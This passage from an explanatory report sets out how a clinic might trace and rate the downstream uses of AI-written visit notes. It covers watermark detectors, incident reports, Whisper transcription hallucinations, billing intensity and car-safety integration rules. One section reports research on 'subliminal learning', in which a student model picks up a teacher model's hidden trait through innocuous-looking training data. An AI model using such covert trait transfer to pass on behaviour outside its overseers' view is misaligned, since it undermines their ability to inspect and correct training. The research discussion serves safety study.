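Averages can also hide a serious use. If 99 calls in a group score 1 and one scores 10, the group averages 1.09. The study leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare but deadly use might not appear at all. The results are better evidence about where agents are used than about any single deployment. Nearly half of the calls, for example, were for software engineering.

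A developer can see much more inside its own product. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, though it learns mostly about programming from them. The note stage's vendor is in a similar position if clinicians work in its app. Suppose its software detects that clinicians at one clinic pasted finished notes back into the app 300 times in a month and asked for a referral letter. The vendor has then discovered a downstream use and has a first estimate of how common it is. It would learn nothing about the clerk's use, because she pasted her three sentences into an ordinary word processor.

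### Evidence from the people who receive the output

Someone who collects many documents can estimate how many contain AI-written text, even with a detector too weak to judge any one of them. Suppose a group of hospitals scans 10,000 letters, of which 100 contain watermarked text, with a detector that finds 80% of such letters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 80 letters correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than half of the flags are mistakes. But the hospitals can correct the total for the known error rates:

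(0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.01

This correction gives the right share, 1%, but doesn't identify the letters that make it up. It works only if the error rates hold for the letters being checked. If clerks have edited the text and the detector now finds just 17% of the marked letters, it flags 116 letters in all, and the correction gives 0.2% instead of 1%.

Detectors that judge style without a key can also mistake a document's format for a sign of AI. When Epoch AI tested three of them, it removed titles and headings so the detectors had to rely on the prose. Anyone scanning clinical letters should do the same, because people and AI scribes may use the same template.

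Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A company whose model writes code can infer that more of its output probably ends up in shared projects, but it can't tell from this figure whether a given function runs a game or a car's brakes, and the function's risk rating depends on that.

Incident databases start from reported problems. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI failures, many of them from the press, such as report 6301, which is the text of the Washington Post's article about the eight platforms. Such an entry can show the clinic a path from an output to a harm that it hadn't considered, as the false diabetes diagnosis in London could. It can't show how often the failure happens, and many failures never reach a reporter. The clinic has to check whether its own system has the same path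 before it adds a row to its list.

A customer's report is more specific. Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. That duty won't apply until the postponed high-risk rules take effect, and the clinic's system may never be high-risk. The duty also applies only after a serious incident, when somebody may already have been hurt.

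The vendor can trace its notes better with a contract that requires clinics to report each new connection before they switch it on. With such a clause, the vendor would have learned in June that its notes were about to feed medication drafts. It still wouldn't have learned about the referral letters, because a clinic can report only the uses it knows about.

### When an output becomes training data

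If the vendor trains its next model on the clinic's notes, tracing becomes much harder. A copied sentence can still resemble its source, but training adjusts a model's weights using many texts at once. Even if the vendor logs that note N17 was in the training set, it would have to train the model with and without N17 to find out whether the note caused a later mistake. Random differences between training runs could still hide the effect of one note in millions.

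A watermark may offer a clue about a whole body of text. Tamim and Khan note that a model trained on watermarked output can inherit traces of the mark. If Claude's watermark turned up in another company's model, that company might have trained on Claude's output. But people can also forge a watermark, or add one by running the text through Claude afterwards. In any case, the trace wouldn't lead back to N17.

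Training can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while doing an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes showed a fondness for cats anyway, an effect they called "subliminal learning".

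*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another group found it in Google's Gemma. But Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that explanation is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about the effect. The explanation is harder to confirm for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights.

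These experiments undermine one argument for a low rating, that billing codes must be safe as training data because they contain no medical advice. They don't show that billing codes would spread a dangerous habit, because a liking for cats is different from a tendency to overstate doses, and the student learned from a whole dataset by one teacher, not from a single output. A rating should therefore cover the whole set of outputs that a vendor trains on. The clinic should ask which model the vendor will train, whether it shares a base with the model that wrote the notes, and what the new model will do.

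### Which findings can change the note stage's rating

| Evidence | Does it identify the stage? | Does it reveal an end use? |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Only the model or its maker | No |
| Content Credentials | If the signed record names it and survives | No, only recorded edits |
| Risk scores across many customers | Rarely | Usually only the next action |
| Analysis of the vendor's own product | Yes | If users do the work there |
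| Estimates for large collections | No | No |
| Incident database | Sometimes | Yes, for the reported case |
| Customer's report | Yes | Yes, if the customer knows it |
| Behaviour of a later model | Very rarely | Yes, but without a reliable link back |

Under the maximum rule, one confirmed case is enough to change a rating. If the hospital reports that a doctor chose a treatment because of a referral letter, and the clinic finds the same sentences in note N17, the letters are an end use of severity 4, however rare they are. A national survey that found AI text in 30% of referral letters would not change the clinic's rating, but it would give the clinic a good reason to check its own letters.

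The clinic can do that with a small sample. Suppose it sends 300 letters a month, checks 50 of them against its notes, and finds copied passages in 10. That suggests about 60 such letters a month, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be from about 35 to 100. If each draws on one note and 2% of those notes contain a material error, about 1.2 letters a month draw on a faulty note, and somewhat fewer repeat the error. That is far below the 20 faulty notes that reach the medication drafts. But the drafts then go through two checks, which on the clinic's first estimate leave 2 wrong orders, while the letters are sent unchecked.

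## Rating a step whose uses are unknown or changing

The clinic can check a suspected use of its notes by sampling its referral letters and counting how often that use occurs. But it doesn't know whether the software vendor trains models on the notes, and staff may find another use for the archive next month. The note stage still needs a rating. The rater can rate it for the worst foreseeable use, rate it for a list of named uses and block all others, or leave it unrated and make each user of the notes responsible for rating their own use.

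### Choosing a rule for an incomplete list

Rating for the worst foreseeable use is the quickest method, and it would have protected the clinic in January. A note about a patient could obviously affect her treatment one day, so the stage would have had a 4 from the start. The rater needs to know the workplace well, but not every reader. However, nearly every stage gets a 4, since almost any text about a patient could affect treatment. The method also fails when nobody imagines the harmful use, and few people would have thought of an insurer refusing a heart scan because of a billing code.

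If the clinic names the permitted uses and blocks the rest, it has to test the notes only for the uses on the list. The main drawback is that a doctor with a good idea for using the archive has to wait for approval. The rater must know what each permitted use does with a note, and the IT staff must know every route by which notes leave the system. Blocking is easier for a clinic than for the providers of general-purpose systems that BSA is worried about, because a clinic can refuse a program access to its notes. It still can't stop a clerk from copying three sentences. If the clinic forbids a use without closing the route to it, the notes may still be used in ways the clinic hasn't tested.

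Leaving the output unrated suits a vendor with many customers. Piorkowski and colleagues argue that an assessor can carry a model's known risks over to a new use, but has to assess the use and its context afresh. The vendor would measure the error rate once, and each clinic would rate its own uses. BSA reads Article 25 of the EU AI Act as dividing the legal duties in a similar way. Each clinic then has to know the error rate, what counted as an error and how the vendor tested, but buyers often don't receive these details. Some of the people doing the assessments will never have done one before. The total harm across all the clinics may also go uncounted, because each clinic sees injuries only rarely.

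The clinic would do best to name the permitted uses and reserve the worst-case rule for readers marked "unknown". Under that rule, an unknown reader counts as severity 4 if its use of the notes could plausibly affect treatment. To keep these provisional 4s from accumulating, the clinic has 60 days to find out what the reader does. If the clinic doesn't find out, it cuts off the reader's access.

### Assumptions of use in car safety

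Makers of microcontrollers and standard software modules sell the same part for many cars, so they can't know what each car will rely on it for. The car standard ISO 26262 lets them develop it as a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, Germany's electrical industry association, explains how this works for software. The maker assumes a set of safety requirements, chooses an integrity level (ASIL) for them, and develops the part to that level. The maker then lists these requirements in a safety manual, along with the conditions the rest of the car must meet, called assumptions of use.

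The integrator, the company that builds the part into a car, compares the assumed safety requirements with the real ones and confirms that the assumptions of use hold. If it can't confirm this, the part is unsuitable or the integrator has to add safety measures. It must also follow the manual's instructions or justify each departure. The chipmaker Microchip likewise makes integrators responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption in its manual.

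This division of work is sensible because the maker knows the part and the integrator knows the car it goes into. It fails if the integrator skips its half, and ZVEI warns that the effort involved is easy to overlook. In the clinic, the integrator was whoever connected the notes to the medication drafts in June, and that person may never have thought of themselves as an integrator.

The clinic has to adapt the method for a language model. ZVEI points out that ordinary software doesn't wear out and fail at random, so a fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. But a language model gets some of its notes wrong, so the clinic's statement needs a measured error rate. The statement also needs a model version and an expiry date, because a vendor can replace the model after the clinic has confirmed everything.

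### A statement for the clinic's notes

With invented figures, the statement might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Visit note from model version 4.2, with the settings of 1 September |
| Permitted uses | Finding past visits; proposing billing codes that a coder reviews; drafting medication orders that a doctor signs, from at most 12% of notes a month |
| Blocked uses | Orders without a signature; looking up allergies in the archive; training models |
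| Allowed only after review | Passages in referral letters, once a doctor has compared them with the recording |
| Error rate | 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen notes had a material error when clinicians compared them with recordings in August (2%, plausible range 1.3–3.1%); no separate figure for medication notes |
| Known gap | Changes of treatment by phone don't appear in any note |
| Checks assumed | Software checks every draft order, and a doctor reads it before signing; 30% of planted errors got past both. Nobody has tested the coder, so the coder earns no credit |
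| Inherited rating | 4, because of the medication orders |
| Expiry | 28 February, or earlier if an event listed below occurs |
| Confirmed by | The person responsible for each permitted use, with the date |

The last line matters most. If the clinic had written such a statement in January, it would have listed only the archive and billing as uses, so whoever connected the medication stage in June would have had to sign for an unlisted use.

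The 12% limit allows for random variation. If 10% of 10,000 notes feed orders on average, the monthly count will usually be within about 60 of 1,000, so a count above 1,200 means something has changed. The clinic can get the count from its provenance records.

### Events that reopen the rating

| Event | Who is likely to know first | What the rater does again |
|---|---|---|
| A new reader of the note | Whoever grants access | Rates the severity of the new use before the connection goes live |
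| A removed or weaker check | The manager who changes the work | Works out the residual rating without the old credit |
| A new model or new settings | The vendor | Measures the error rate and repeats the test with planted errors |
| More than 12% of notes feeding orders | Whoever keeps the provenance records | Recalculates the errors and retests the doctors at the new workload |

*AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) describes how the human check on billing codes could disappear. Many providers already use tools that suggest codes for human coders to review. Newer tools may assign the codes themselves, which could make coders faster or replace them. One developer claims more than 95% accuracy for its software. If that means up to 5% of bills are wrong, a clinic with 10,000 visits a month could send up to 500 wrong bills, compared with the 200 that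 start from a faulty note.

A check can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that vLLM, a program for running AI models, lacks several settings that people use to stop the speech recognition model Whisper from writing text when nobody is speaking. A vendor that moved Whisper to vLLM could truthfully tell the clinic that the model hadn't changed, so the clinic's statement covers settings as well as the version.

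Now suppose the clinic starts drafting orders for repeat prescriptions, and the share of notes feeding orders rises from 10% to 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notes feeding orders a month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty notes among them | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong orders, if 30% get past both checks | 6 | 18 |
| Residual score, including billing and archive | 8,200 | 20,200 |
| Residual rating | 3 | 4 |

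The inherited rating stays at 4, so a clinic that recorded only that rating would see no reason to act, even though the expected number of wrong orders has tripled. The new residual score is barely above the example cut-off of 20,000, so the 12 extra wrong orders a month are more informative than the change in level.

Even 18 wrong orders may be too low an estimate. The doctors now have three times as many drafts to read, and if they hurry and miss 40% of the errors, there will be 24 wrong orders. The staff who could carefully check all 1,000 drafts can now check only a third of the 3,000. The 2% fault rate also may not hold for the 2,000 additional notes. If 5% of them are faulty, 120 faulty notes in total will reach the drafts instead of 60. The clinic should therefore hold the share at 12% until it has tested a sample of the new notes and retested the doctors.

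### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI's Whisper is a speech recognition model that anyone can download. OpenAI advised against using it where errors could seriously affect decisions. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

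The main evidence of danger at the time came from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which Schellmann co-wrote. In spring 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews through Whisper and confirmed invented passages in 187 of them, or 1.4%. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and in 1.2% of the others. When the researchers ran the 187 recordings again that December, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. None of the recordings was of a doctor's visit, so the 1.4% isn't an error rate for clinical notes.

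Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. It also splits each note into separate facts and has a language model check them against the transcript and what is known about the patient. This check may not help if Whisper invents a drug in the transcript, and the main safeguard is then the doctor's memory. Nabla keeps a recording only if the clinician opts in and the patient consents, because it considers routine storage a greater ethical and privacy problem. It also said that nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million visits, but without recordings users are unlikely to notice a plausible invention.

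One version of Whisper still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, according to Zolkepli. He tested that version on 42 clips of room noise without speech, and it wrote words for 26. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The results depend on the audio and on what counts as output, so the clinic's statement describes its test.

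Researchers have found partial remedies. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Zolkepli's best retrained version wrote words for only one of the 42 clips, but still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices. A Malay version by another developer was much less prone than the original to invent text from noise, but recognised only 41.1% of the test phrases that were in the audio. If the clinic's vendor switched to a model like that, the notes might contain fewer invented drugs but more missing allergies, so the clinic has to test for both after a model change.

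OpenAI had no practical way to see how people used a model they had downloaded. Under the integrator's rule from car safety, Nabla would have had to compare OpenAI's warning with its own plan before building a medical product on Whisper, and justify the departure in writing. This would have exposed the conflict earlier, and hospitals could have asked for the document. Nabla might have had a good justification, given its extra training and checks. Hospitals could also have kept recordings of a small sample of visits, with consent, to measure the error rate themselves.

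Developers also use Whisper's transcripts as training data. Zolkepli lists several speech models trained on them, including two from NVIDIA in 2025. The developers filter out invented passages first, but he argues that the new models can still learn to invent text because their training data has too few examples where the correct output is no text. The evidence is mixed, since *Calm-Whisper* mentions a finding that one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less on long recordings than Whisper does. If developers recorded which model wrote each training transcript, later developers would at least know what to test for.

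### Notes that raise bills and decide on coverage

Hospitals adopted AI scribes largely to reduce paperwork. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute brought together leaders from health systems, insurers and technology companies. One conclusion, according to the institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), was that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity (billing more visits as complex, and therefore expensive). Some vendors use this as a selling point. Axios cites a case study in which one scribe brought in up to $1,000 more a month per provider.

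The cause is in dispute. Trilliant Health, a market research company, found a rise in expensive outpatient codes at six large health systems that had adopted scribes, using claims from 2018 to 2024, as ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* describes. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) covers an estimate of $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years, which came from a data company that works with insurers. The American Hospital Association, in AHA's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated and blames them for ignoring other causes. Trilliant's head of research also allows that the notes may simply have become more accurate, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*

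Claims data alone can't settle this, because they contain the billing codes but not the conversations. The clinic could track the share of visits it bills at the higher levels, starting before it introduces the scribe. If the share jumps, staff can compare a sample of those bills with the recordings to see whether the extra details are real. GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, so a clinic that wants this check has to arrange for them to be kept before it buys a tool.

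A more serious change is happening in prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. PHTI describes a joint project by Highmark, an insurer, and Abridge, a scribe company, to combine documentation, the insurer's rules and the coverage decision during the visit. If the note leaves out that a patient has already tried physiotherapy, the insurer could refuse to cover her scan. PHTI calls the current examples narrow and not yet ready to scale.

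The insurer's program would add a new use of the clinic's note, probably with severity 4, and it could come with a routine software update. The clinic could find the program in a log of every program with access to the notes, but possibly only after the first refusal. To avoid finding out that late, the clinic can keep new connections off by default until somebody has rated the use and signed the statement.
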